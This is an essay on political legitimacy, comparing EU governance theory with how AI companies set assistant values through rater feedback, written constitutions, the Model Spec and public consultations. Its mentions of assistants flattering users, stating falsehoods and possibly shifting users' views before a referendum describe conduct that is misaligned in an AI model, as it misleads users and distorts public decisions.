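The political scientist Jens Steffek also argued in 2015 that output legitimacy means serving the public interest, and that effectiveness alone is not enough. Suppose a port authority deepens a harbour ahead of schedule and under budget, but the work ruins the fishing on which a nearby village depends. The authority was effective, but it solved a problem only the shipping companies had. Scharpf could accept most of this, because he defines output legitimacy by solutions to *common* problems and wants institutions that special interests cannot capture. The objection is stronger against people who use "output" to mean good performance of any kind, as the company would if it pointed to high satisfaction scores.

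But someone must decide what the public interest is. Scharpf himself says that in the republican tradition, which emphasises collective self-government, theory cannot define the common good, and governors and citizens have to work it out as they govern. This leads to an objection associated with Claudia Sternberg, that input and output legitimacy depend on each other. If people have no say in what counts as a good result, an institution may do very well by a standard they don't share.

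The European Central Bank illustrates her point. It kept prices stable, as its mandate required, while millions of people lost their jobs, and voters had no practical way to tell it that jobs mattered too. Weak participation damaged the bank's results as well as its authority.

Defenders of output legitimacy can rightly reply that some results, such as clean water, are good by almost anyone's standard, which is why an institution with a narrow technical task can manage with little participation. But this argument covers fewer cases than it seems to, because even a water company has to decide who pays for the pipes. It covers very little of what an AI assistant should say about assisted dying, where people disagree about what a good answer would be. Where people get the values they use to judge the answer is a further problem.

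Another criticism draws on the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who distinguished the authority of a law from its desirability. Someone can recognise that a law binds her and still think it foolish, or admire a proposal that binds nobody. On this view, good performance shows only that a policy is desirable. If a stranger repaves your street without asking and bills every household, you don't owe him the money, even if the work is excellent and the price is fair, because he had no right to charge you.

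Scharpf has a partial answer, because his argument is about how an institution generally works, not whether a particular decision turned out well. A borrower who hates a rise in interest rates may still accept it because she thinks an independent bank usually serves people like her. She recognises the bank's authority while disliking its decision, the distinction Oakeshott wanted to preserve.

The critic can answer that a paver with a perfect twenty-year record still can't bill people who never hired him. Reliability is a good reason to give someone authority, but somebody has to give it. This seems right, and it helps explain why oversight by elected politicians matters so much. When a parliament sets up a central bank, the law gives the bank its authority, and the bank's record gives parliament a reason not to change the law. In the euro crisis, the Commission and the lending governments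 used the promise of good results to justify powers that Greek and Portuguese voters could not withdraw.

Unlike the paver, the company can reply that its users chose the product and can stop using it. A user who dislikes how the assistant talks about assisted dying can switch to another one, so the company needs less authority over her than a government would. But if the assistant changes enough minds before a referendum on assisted dying, the result will also bind people who have never used it.

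## What can a good process add, and what can it not replace?

The company in the survey example could also defend how it reached its decision. A process that fully met the throughput standard would show that the company took care, and that care would give the decision throughput legitimacy. It would still not show that users agree with the company or that its assistant talks sensibly about assisted dying. Schmidt, who did most to develop the idea of throughput legitimacy, thinks a good process is necessary but cannot make up for weak participation or bad results.

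### From bureaucratic routine to a third standard

Easton used "throughput" only for what happens inside bureaucracies. Caby and Frehen (2021), in *How to Produce and Measure Throughput Legitimacy?*, trace the wider meaning to two political scientists. Michael Zürn used the term in 1998 for the democratic principles that govern decision-making, and Yannis Papadopoulos used it in 2003 to mean fair procedure. Papadopoulos thought that procedures in which citizens can express their views "can enhance the acceptance of decisions, no matter their content", which is a claim about perceived legitimacy. If he is right, a council that closes a library will face less anger by holding a proper hearing first, even when the hearing doesn't change the decision.

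When Schmidt took up the term in 2010, she credited Zürn, Papadopoulos and a few other scholars, mainly in Germany and neighbouring countries. She thought most of them had overlooked organised groups of citizens or treated such groups only as a source of input. In Brussels these groups also meet with the officials drafting laws, and she included those meetings in throughput.

Her 2010 paper named four qualities of a good process: efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness. By 2013 she had renamed the first "efficacy" and added inclusiveness. In 2010 she hoped for a "virtuous circle" in which improving any one of the three standards would strengthen the others, though she already suspected that better rules could do little more than avoid putting citizens off. In 2013 she made that suspicion central to the theory.

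### The five criteria

Efficacy means doing the work of government competently and without needless delay. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, separates it from effectiveness, which is about whether a policy works. Slow, badly organised negotiations can therefore produce a good law, and an efficient ministry can carry out a useless one. Her example of poor efficacy is the unanimity rule for treaty changes, which became a serious problem in the mid-2000s, when the number of governments negotiating nearly doubled. French and Dutch voters rejected a Constitutional Treaty, and the Lisbon Treaty that followed was repeatedly delayed. There is an input argument for keeping the rule, because it protects each country's say over its own affairs. Schmidt would still prefer a very large majority, with opt-outs for countries that disagree.

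Accountability means that officials have to explain what they did to a particular body, which can question them and perhaps punish them. This differs from electoral accountability, which belongs to input legitimacy, because a government has to keep giving reasons for what it does after voters have chosen it. The European Central Bank, for example, explains its decisions to the European Parliament and hears members' concerns, but its mandate does not oblige it to act on them. The finance ministers of the euro countries were even less accountable when they negotiated the Greek rescue, because they met as an informal group that reported to nobody.

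Transparency means that people can find out how decisions are made as well as what they are. The Council has streamed its meetings live since 2006, but its president can stop the recording and usually does when the subject is controversial. Where the rules require a public debate, ministers tend to negotiate over lunch or in the corridors. But publishing more can also make it harder to follow decisions, and the Commission has put so many documents online that citizens struggle to tell which ones matter. Some secrecy is reasonable. The European Stability Mechanism, a fund that supports euro countries in financial trouble, keeps the reasons for its investment decisions private because it fears that investors would use them to profit at the expense of the country it is trying to help.

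Openness means that any group that wants a say can reach the policymakers. Inclusiveness means that policymakers also make sure they hear from a balanced range of groups. A consultation that anyone may answer is open, but it isn't inclusive if 200 of the 210 replies come from industry. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, critics accused the Commission of listening mainly to business. It responded by helping to create European associations of women, consumers and others, though Schmidt questions how much this changed.

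The Commission's remedy helped to create some of the groups whose views the Commission then took into account, much as Disch's candidate helped to create the renters. The new associations may well have represented interests that women and consumers already had. But an institution could meet the inclusiveness criterion using only groups it had set up itself, so the criterion cannot replace a test of where preferences come from.

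### Rules and relationships

Schmidt thinks that reading an institution's rulebook covers only half of the matter, even though it would be enough to judge the institution on most of these criteria. Institutional throughput, as she calls it, depends on the quality of the rules, while constructive throughput depends on how the people who work under them deal with one another.

Two bodies that worked on the same constitutional treaty illustrate the difference between arguing and bargaining. In the Constitutional Convention, ideas about how to make the Union more democratic flowed fairly freely, at least at first. Schmidt describes its debates as close to an ideal public discussion, and cites Thomas Risse and Mareike Kleine, who studied the Convention as an example of throughput. The conference of governments that followed went back to bargaining behind closed doors. A minister who is bargaining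 might accept a neighbour's fishing quota in return for help with a farm subsidy, whereas a minister who is arguing has to show that the quota is right and may discover that it is wrong.

Good rules and good relationships don't always go together. Committees of national experts help the Commission settle the details of laws, with little scrutiny from the Parliament. Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer nevertheless described the committees' discussions as a form of "supranational deliberative democracy", because the experts reason together in search of agreement. Schmidt is doubtful, and asks whether experts talking to officials has much to do with citizens' participation or simply helps to develop better policies. Outsiders also can't check the quality of a discussion as easily as a published rule, especially when the discussion is private.

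### How most European laws are made

Most European laws come out of trilogues, closed meetings in which a handful of people from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a compromise. Under the procedure that Schmidt calls co-decision, the Parliament and the Council can need several rounds of amendments to agree on a law. If the negotiators agree early, they can skip most of those rounds. The share of laws passed through such early agreements rose from 28 per cent in 1999–2004 to 80 per cent in 2004–2009.

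Trilogues do well on efficacy, because fewer rounds mean quicker laws and less risk of deadlock. They do badly on transparency, because the public can read the Commission's proposal and the final law but cannot see who gave up what in between. They also weaken accountability, because by the time members of the Parliament vote on the result, the compromise is difficult to reopen. National parliaments were in roughly the same position when they received the euro rescue agreements.

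The Parliament's negotiators come mainly from the larger party groups, so the process fails on inclusiveness because smaller groups have much less say. Openness probably suffers too, since a trade association with a contact in the room can follow changes to a text and object in time, while a small charity may first hear of them when the law is finished. The arrangement also weakens input legitimacy, because some Europeans voted for the parties that are not in the negotiations.

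It is less clear how trilogues affect the quality of the discussion. Schmidt cites research on the Council which found that secrecy helps governments strike deals they could not reach if people at home knew exactly what they had conceded. Negotiators may therefore be franker in private, but they are still bargaining.

Each of the obvious remedies has drawbacks. If the Parliament broadcast the meetings, the real negotiations might happen over lunch instead, as they did in the Council. Giving all its members more control over the negotiators would improve accountability, but it would also cause more conflict with the Council and delay laws. Publishing each draft as it changed might be a better compromise, though it would reveal some of the concessions that secrecy protects. Schmidt offers no formula for weighing gains on one criterion against losses on another, so two people could honestly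 apply all five criteria to trilogues and disagree about whether trilogues are legitimate.

### Why a bad process counts for more than a good one

Participation and results can partly offset each other, within the limits Scharpf describes. By contrast, Schmidt argues that even an excellent procedure will not make people accept a policy that fails or that they had no say in, but a corrupt, incompetent, biased or oppressive one can discredit a policy that works and that people voted for.

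Her main example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 after charges of nepotism and abuse of contracts. One commissioner, Édith Cresson, had signed a large contract for her personal dentist to do research on HIV. The Commission had successfully negotiated the run-up to the euro and to the admission of new member states, but the scandal overshadowed both. It also gave critics another reason to call the Union undemocratic, although citizens' votes counted as much as before. Schmidt sees the same pattern in national politics. Richard Nixon's cover-up of the Watergate burglary cast doubt on his other achievements, including his environmental policies and the opening to China. She thinks Tony Blair lost more legitimacy through his government's handling of the evidence on Iraqi weapons than through the decision to invade.

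European officials have treated good procedure as what Schmidt calls a "cordon sanitaire", a barrier that reassures people that nothing will corrupt decisions made in Brussels. When the barrier works, the public hardly notices it. After the Santer scandal, the new Commission tightened its spending controls so much that contracting and reporting became massively inefficient. The political scientist Christopher Lord has suggested that the Commission may be the most closely controlled executive in the world, yet it still seems remote and unaccountable to most citizens. Anchrit Wille calls this the "accountability paradox".

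Some of this asymmetry may reflect news coverage. Journalists report a contract for a commissioner's dentist and ignore the thousands that officials award properly. If that were the whole explanation, the asymmetry would apply only to perceived legitimacy.

A better reason to accept the asymmetry in the normative sense is that a process needs something to work on. In the dam example, the governor counted every ballot honestly, but that did not repair five years of one-sided broadcasts. If he had allowed a free campaign and then stuffed the ballot boxes, the campaign would not have made the result legitimate. An honest count is necessary for a legitimate vote but gives the winner very little legitimacy by itself.

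This argument shows that process can't replace participation, but it may still improve participation or results. Schmidt thinks that consulting interest groups can supplement elections and lead to better policies.

### How well can researchers measure it?

Testing these claims requires a way to tell a good process from a bad one. In January 2020, Caby and Frehen searched a large academic database for English-language articles and book chapters on "throughput legitimacy". They found 98, 45 of them published in 2018 and 2019. They used software to sort the abstracts by vocabulary and map the citations between works, then chose 23 prominent or representative publications to read in full. Only eight of these measured throughput legitimacy.

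Those eight measured rather different things. One used two indicators and another twelve, and most covered only some of the criteria. They also disagreed about what makes a process good. Some researchers gave credit for a clear mandate and procedure from the start, while others thought participants should be able to change the agenda and procedure along the way. The first group would therefore rate a consultation with strict rules higher than the second would.

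Most of the eight studies used yes-or-no questions and answered them from case studies. Asking only whether outside groups took part gives the same answer for one token charity as for a full range of groups. Two studies instead asked participants how far they agreed with statements about the process. This gives a finer scale, but it measures perceived legitimacy, and only among people who were already taking part. Caby and Frehen conclude that researchers cannot properly compare findings across cases.

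The review searched for a single phrase, so it missed a great deal of work on transparency or accountability that doesn't use that phrase. It also selected the 23 publications partly for their influence, so the proportion that measured throughput may be different in the other 75.

Schmidt argued that a poor process damages input and output legitimacy, while a good one goes largely unnoticed by the general public. Arnout Geeraert's twelve-indicator study of formal European talks between employers and players in professional football supports the first claim. He found that input and output legitimacy suffered when the quality of the process fell. A survey of participants in 166 Dutch water projects suggests that a good process can also improve results, at least in the eyes of insiders. Where managers encouraged people with different views to engage with one another, participants rated the process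 higher, and the projects in turn performed better. The survey provides little evidence about the general public.

The third study is Munta's case study of European Semester Officers, who discuss the Union's recommended economic reforms with national authorities and interest groups. Munta found that these discussions increased support for the reforms at home, but that the officers failed to pass on what they had heard in a way that influenced decisions in Brussels. Much as Papadopoulos predicted, people became readier to accept decisions that they had not changed, so it is hard to see how the talks made the reforms more rightful.

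The effect may wear off if people realize that their participation is only for show. Iusmen and Boswell studied a British health service initiative and a European forum on children's rights, and argue that token participation can make people more cynical than no participation at all.

### Input that changes on the way

Schmidt later restated her theory with the political scientist Matthew Wood in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (2019). They set efficacy aside as mainly a technical matter and keep the other four criteria. They call throughput an "umbrella concept", meaning it covers several good qualities that need not occur together, and they warn against treating it as a checklist.

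One danger they see in the middle of policymaking is the "corruption" of citizen input. They mean that what citizens asked for can become distorted while officials and organised groups work on it, even if nobody takes a bribe.

Sandra Kröger studied European associations that speak for national groups. In surveys and interviews, she found some distance between the associations and the people they claimed to represent, especially among anti-poverty and environmental groups. Suppose a tenants' group in Lisbon wants a limit on rents, but the European association it belongs to asks the European Commission for "a strategy on affordable housing". The Commission has then consulted a group that speaks for tenants without hearing that the Lisbon tenants want a rent limit.

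David Coen and Alexander Katsaitis found a related problem in European Parliament committee hearings. Think tanks took part more often than any other kind of organisation. As the discussion became more specific, groups without the right expertise dropped out, which reduced political disagreement. The hearings could still appear inclusive.

These studies give a good reason to examine the middle of the process, because a survey of citizens and a list of policies would not reveal either problem. The same thing could happen inside the AI company if its staff lost the respondents' doubts and conditions when turning 58 per cent support into training instructions. But the "corruption" that worries Schmidt and Wood begins only once citizens have expressed a preference, and none of their four criteria concerns how people formed that preference. If the assistant had already changed its users' minds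 about assisted dying, a process free of this corruption would pass the changed opinion to the developers intact.

### Does procedure crowd out substance?

Two critics of throughput legitimacy took part in the same 2019 symposium as Schmidt and Wood. In *The limits of proceduralism*, Steffek (2019) attributes the idea's popularity to a wider shift in political science from studying what governments decide to studying how they decide it. Researchers had become interested in "governance", the ways many public and private bodies make decisions together, and throughput gave them a standard for judging it.

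In Schmidt and Wood's account, Steffek objects that such a standard tells institutions to follow good procedures without prompting more fundamental questions. He doubts that procedure has much to do with Europeans' discontent, and points to mass migration, economic stagnation, and populist movements that appeal to national identity and fair distribution. For example, a worker whose factory has closed under a European competition rule gains little from being able to read the minutes of the relevant meetings.

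Owen Parker argues that institutions can't live up to the ideal. He traces the ideal to the Forward Studies Unit, a think tank inside the Commission that made radical proposals in the 1990s for bringing public deliberation into policymaking. Little of this survived in the Commission's 2001 White Paper on governance, or in the "open method of coordination", under which governments review one another's policies in areas such as employment. The reviews appeared to involve many people, but national governments kept the power.

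Parker thinks timidity doesn't fully explain this. A discussion that aims at consensus has to leave out people who reject its terms. A forum on how best to open railways to competition, for instance, has no obvious place for someone who thinks competition is the problem. On this view, attempts at inclusive deliberation will always exclude some people.

Schmidt and Wood largely accept the theoretical criticism, but reply that both critics expect too much from throughput, which was never meant to stand alone. If scholars judged the Union by input alone, it would almost certainly fail, because citizens participate most at the national level. But that verdict would not help anyone find out which committee was shutting people out, as the studies of interest groups and hearings did. Schmidt and Wood concede that such studies won't cure Europe's democratic discontent, but ask whether it is reasonable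 to expect that of them.

This answers Steffek's point about migration and stagnation well enough, since nobody in the debate claims that better procedure would solve either problem. It also weakens Parker's objection, because even if every forum excludes somebody, one that excludes a few opponents of competition is still more inclusive than one that admits only think tanks.

Steffek's complaint that the concept has "fuzzy borders" is harder to answer. Schmidt had conceded the problem in 2010, and in 2019 she still found it hard to separate input from throughput when interest groups testify at hearings. Majone, the defender of the "regulatory state", counts the accountability of regulators as output, while Schmidt counts it as throughput. Caby and Frehen even include referenda, which most people would consider a clear case of input, among the activities they say can produce throughput legitimacy.

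The blurred borders matter because Schmidt's asymmetry depends on telling the standards apart. If a researcher counts consultations that influence policy as input and those that don't as throughput, it is true by definition that process cannot replace participation. The claim is empirical only if researchers decide how to classify a consultation before they know how it turned out.

Steffek also warns that throughput "lends itself to apologetic uses" when people apply it to technocratic institutions that no majority controls. Schmidt's theory rules out this use, since she holds that good procedure can't replace missing votes. But her description of the Union suggests that it happens anyway. She writes that the Union has responded to lost participation mainly by improving its procedures, and she warns officials not to assume that following the rules makes up for bad results. An unelected body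 can publish its documents and hold consultations without giving up any power, which is usually easier than letting voters overrule it.

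## How are AI values set today, and how do they score on the three standards?

AI companies have also found it easier to offer procedure than power. They publish more of their rules than they used to, and some have consulted the public, but they still make the final decisions about how their assistants behave. The consultations supplement two methods that don't involve the public, in which paid raters supply the values or company staff write them down.

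### Training on human ratings

A newly trained language model has only learned to continue text, so it can produce almost any opinion on assisted dying. Developers then train it further to behave like an assistant. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has three steps:

1. Paid raters, following the company's instructions, compare several answers to the same question and choose the ones they prefer.
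2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score. In the usual version, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean 50 per cent, and a gap of one point means about 73 per cent.
3. Developers adjust the assistant over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores.

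The last step can turn a narrow majority into a uniform policy. If 58 per cent of raters prefer an answer that presents assisted dying as a personal choice, that answer scores only about a third of a point higher than the alternative. But an assistant trained to earn high scores may give that answer almost every time, unless developers penalise large departures from its earlier behaviour. The view of the other 42 per cent can then almost disappear from the assistant's answers, even if nobody decided that it should.

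Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that the raters are a small group of contractors who take instructions from an even smaller group of employees. Outsiders can't easily tell how a particular comparison affected a particular answer. Someone with enough money could also bribe the raters or influence the political climate they live in. The method has produced assistants that many people find useful. But Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list faults in today's systems, including false statements, biased answers and a tendency to flatter users.

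### Writing the rules down

In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write principles and a language model judges which of two answers fits them better. These judgements replace many of the comparisons that people would otherwise make. Anthropic's early constitution for its assistant, Claude, was a list of short principles. The version published in January 2026 is a long document in which the company explains its reasons and sets only a few absolute prohibitions.

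OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has revised several times. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Nobody using the model can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, but users can change defaults. For example, someone could ask the assistant to argue the Catholic case against assisted dying even if it normally sets out several views.

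Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and dozens of employees have written parts of it. A group from several departments approves the final text. OpenAI also takes comments from the public, but it mentions no outside body whose approval it needs.

OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months, so its models don't yet follow the whole text. Training can also teach them behaviour that conflicts with it. OpenAI has published tests for finding these gaps and reports that compliance has improved over time, though it designed the tests itself. Because the Spec is public, critics can at least tell whether a bad answer was a mistake or intended.

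### Collective Constitutional AI

Public consultations add a recorded target, which is the public preference that a procedure records and passes to developers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a 2023 consultation in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public deliberation about technology, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution. Participants used Polis, an online platform where they submitted statements and voted on each other's. The organisers favoured statements supported by groups that otherwise disagreed over statements popular with only one large group.

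According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the public's constitution had 75 principles and overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written. It put more weight on impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described what the assistant should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models scored equally well on performance tests, and the one trained on the public's constitution was less biased.

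*Alignment as Jurisprudence* treats this as a sign that AI development could become more democratic, but the evidence for that is limited. The researchers showed that Anthropic could train a model on the public's principles without making it worse on these tests. They had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its constitution, so it is less clear that the model did what the public had asked.

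Some of the requests were also vague. Klingefjord et al. quote statements such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing." A hospice nurse who opposes assisted dying and a campaigner for it could both vote for the second statement and expect opposite answers.

The public's model was an experiment, but Anthropic reported in its 2024 documentation for Claude 3 that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of the assistant it sold.

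### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Their views led to some changes, although the company admitted the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI published the results of a fuller exercise in August 2025.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English. Without reading the Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 questions on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers by applying the Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Their disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or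 graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of consent than it looks, because participants could only rank answers that OpenAI had generated to questions it had chosen. OpenAI also concedes that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect that training.

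OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed amendments. In one, a model suggested changes and tested whether they increased agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher could infer that participants would want an assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. A company would need to get this kind of detail right on assisted dying.

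Staff then reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. A proposal was less likely to be adopted if it affected one of the Spec's higher-ranking rules. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on generating political content. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views, and it acknowledges that such a heavily automated process may not provide enough legitimacy.

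In January 2026 the company released more of the same participants' responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated criteria for a good answer from minus 10 to plus 10 and could add their own. For example, participants wanted an answer on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy to include evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides.

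The researchers published the full set of criteria, including those that conflict, alongside a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per question. They admit that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. To test the criteria, they asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new answers. When comparing two answers, people preferred the one that better met the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

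The criteria are useful for comparing models, and the researchers published them partly so that others could study the disagreements. The researchers did not commit OpenAI to training on the criteria, and they note that the criteria reflect the participants' views, not the company's.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and his co-authors asked a representative sample of 500 Americans about three questions chosen to be divisive, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what mattered in answering such a question, then summarised the reply as a value on a "values card", such as helping the girl choose for herself without imposing an agenda. Participants compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in that situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a network, the "moral graph", which shows the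 values that people tended to move towards.

Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ended up at the top of the graph, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest. The researchers did not train a model on the graph but left that to future work.

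These approval figures measure perceived legitimacy among participants. The interviews may also have altered some of the views they recorded. One of the researchers' examples starts with the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" and ends with a value about helping the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. Someone who believes that abortion is wrong might not recognise that value as her own. This resembles the problem Schmidt and Wood found in Brussels, where the meaning of input can change as other people handle it.

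The researchers' organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, was also one of the teams in OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI project, which supported experiments in public participation. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) reports that OpenAI did not try to steer the teams, but many felt it had little interest in their results, and some suspected it already had a plan. The paper argues that participation is "in name only" if developers settle a model's purpose before they consult anyone.

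*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows how many decisions the consultations left out. The public could also have a say in whether to build a system at all, which data to collect, who labels it and what the training rewards, but developers usually make these choices centrally. If a company has already decided to sell its assistant to hospices, for example, a public constitution can't reverse that decision.

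### Scores on the three standards

The methods score as follows, judged by how companies and researchers have used them so far.

| Method | Input | Output | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Weak: contractors supply the preferences and staff write their instructions | Partial: useful assistants, but Kolt and colleagues list persistent faults | Weak: outsiders can't trace a rating's effect on an answer |
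| Company-written document | Weak: the public can comment on the Model Spec, but staff decide | Partial: OpenAI reports better compliance, on its own tests | Partial: public text and reasons, but no outside approval |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Partial: a representative American sample, but an experimental model | Partial: equal performance and less bias, but no measure of whether the model obeyed | Partial: public data and a clear method, but no body to hold Anthropic to the result |
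| OpenAI's 2025 consultation | Partial: about 1,000 people influenced the Spec, but staff chose which changes to adopt | Unproven: 80 per cent agreement with the Spec does not show that answers helped anyone | Partial: public data and frank limitations, but no final check with participants |
| Moral graph | Partial: a representative American sample, but three questions and no trained model | Untested | Fairly strong: participants could inspect the result, and 89 per cent called it fair |

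None of the consultations scores well on input, because the people consulted could not require a company to do anything. The moral graph scores better on throughput partly because it was small, so its organisers did not have to reconcile the result with a product launch, a safety policy or customers' complaints, all of which can distort a process after the public's part in it ends.

Accountability is the weakest part of throughput for all of these methods, because none of them makes developers answer to an outside body. OpenAI explained why it turned down some proposals, but it did so voluntarily, in its own blog post.

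### Which goals need more than good results?

A weak input score matters less for a policy that asks little of people, by Scharpf's salience condition. To apply it to AI, one has to know which goals people agree on. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. They asked how important four features were when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The average answers were:

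| Goal | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Accuracy and safety had the broadest support, so a company could justify most of its work on them by results. If its assistant gave the wrong dose for a medicine, few people would care whether a survey had approved its accuracy policy. Support was lower for promoting an "aspirational view of society" and, particularly in Germany, for reducing bias. These goals require someone to decide what a fair or better society looks like, and results can't settle that because people would disagree about which results are good.

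The differences between groups show a similar but less clear pattern. Women cared more than men about safety and bias. Supporters of the Democratic Party in the United States and the Greens in Germany rated all four goals higher than others did. Political ideology affected support for promoting social values more in the United States than in Germany. People who used AI more also gave higher ratings, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether using AI changed their minds.

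Average scores don't distinguish indifference from opposition. A respondent might rate the promotion of social values a 2 because she doesn't care about it, or because she strongly objects to a company telling her how to live. The difference matters a great deal under Scharpf's condition. Respondents were also answering as customers, but someone who never uses an assistant may still care what it tells voters.

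People who agree on a goal can also disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone wants an assistant to avoid harmful content, but OpenAI's participants disagreed with the Spec most often about political, sexual and conspiratorial material, where people dispute what counts as harm. On assisted dying, one person may think it is harmful to describe a Swiss clinic to a terminally ill woman, while another thinks it is harmful to refuse. Results can therefore justify safety as a general goal, but not a decision about what counts as unsafe.

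Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect some of the differences between countries to fade as more people use AI. More than a quarter of the Germans in their survey had never used it, compared with about a tenth of the Americans.

### Is a well-aligned system already legitimate?

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making systems behave as someone intends, or in accordance with human values. They disagree about whether aligning a system well would also make a company's power over the system's values legitimate.

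In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that people disagree too deeply about morality for developers to build one moral theory into AI, even a true one. He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection. He suggested starting from values that many cultures share, from what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or from voting and other ways of combining views. In his view, choosing principles fairly is part of aligning an AI system properly.

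For assisted dying, a fair principle might be that an AI explains the law, the options and the main moral views without promoting any of those views. A Catholic and a secular doctor could both accept this, though perhaps neither would choose it first. But the principle doesn't settle who decides that it is fair, or who can change it.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) thinks this second problem needs separate treatment. He says alignment concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, and legitimacy concerns "by what right those objectives are set and enforced". He compares AI with social media. Platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet the public came to question why a few firms should make the rules. Meta, Facebook's owner, responded by setting up an Oversight Board that works somewhat like a court. Abiri thinks such bodies can justify how a company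 moderates speech but can't explain why it should have that power.

The social media example doesn't fully separate the two. Many people also blamed the platforms for false news and for harming teenagers, so some of the lost trust may have been a response to bad results. Abiri's distinction still holds, because someone with no right to decide can still make an excellent assistant, like the stranger who repaved the street without asking.

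Abiri means perceived legitimacy, while Gabriel is mainly concerned with what people could reasonably endorse, which is closer to normative legitimacy, so both can be right. But if legitimacy depended only on what people believe, an assistant could make its constitution legitimate by persuading its users to admire it.

Kolt and his colleagues, who include Gabriel, propose designing AI systems to follow the laws that would apply to a human doing the same thing. An assistant that sells insurance, for instance, should not commit fraud. The group criticises companies for training models on policies written by their own staff, and says that the choice of principles for a constitution is often opaque and lacks enough public input. Legal rules in a democracy, by contrast, ideally come from open and accountable procedures that people already recognise.

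Legal alignment gives some, but not all, of an assistant's values a better source than a company meeting. The group proposing it calls it a "lower bound". The law may forbid an assistant to help arrange a death in one country and allow it in another, so someone has to decide which country's law applies. In most places, the law also leaves open how to talk to a frightened patient about dying, so a company still has to decide that.

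Abiri would instead bring the company's rulemaking under public authority. He wants institutions that people already accept to help write the rules, reasons to be given in a form that local people find credible, and anyone who challenges a decision to get an impartial review. For example, a national medical council might help write its country's rules on assisted dying and hear complaints about them. Abiri is cautious about the benefits and says that law can't manufacture trust.

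The developers don't claim that good behaviour alone gives them the right to choose. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Its main argument for the Model Spec is that greater intelligence can't settle disputes about values. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to argue about, and the model would make the decisions. OpenAI also gives users wide control over the defaults because it doesn't want to judge morality for everyone.

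This is a good argument for publishing rules, but a weaker one for letting OpenAI write them. A legislature could publish rules too.

Anthropic's justification depends more on law. In its 2026 constitution, it grants that its final say over Claude's oversight does not come from any special virtue or wisdom. It argues instead that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and that it would be dangerous for an AI system to choose a different overseer for itself. The danger is a strong reason for Claude to defer to Anthropic, but it leaves open whether the public should accept what Anthropic decides. Legal responsibility does not settle that question either, since the law makes a newspaper's owner responsible for what it prints without giving the owner any authority over its readers.

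### Where the comparison with the European Union breaks down

The newspaper example also shows the limits of judging a company by standards made for governments. Nobody expects an editor to hold a vote before publishing an editorial on assisted dying. People can face penalties for breaking European Union law, but not for ignoring an assistant's advice. A poor input score is therefore less damning for a company than for the European Commission, and the company needs stronger authority only as its influence starts to resemble a government's.

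Abiri believes this has already happened with platforms and search engines, which he and a co-author call "too public to be fully private". AI assistants differ from newspapers in ways that support his view. A newspaper's readers can all see the same editorial and argue with it in public, while an assistant talks to millions of people privately, often in the manner of a neutral adviser, and may give each a different answer.

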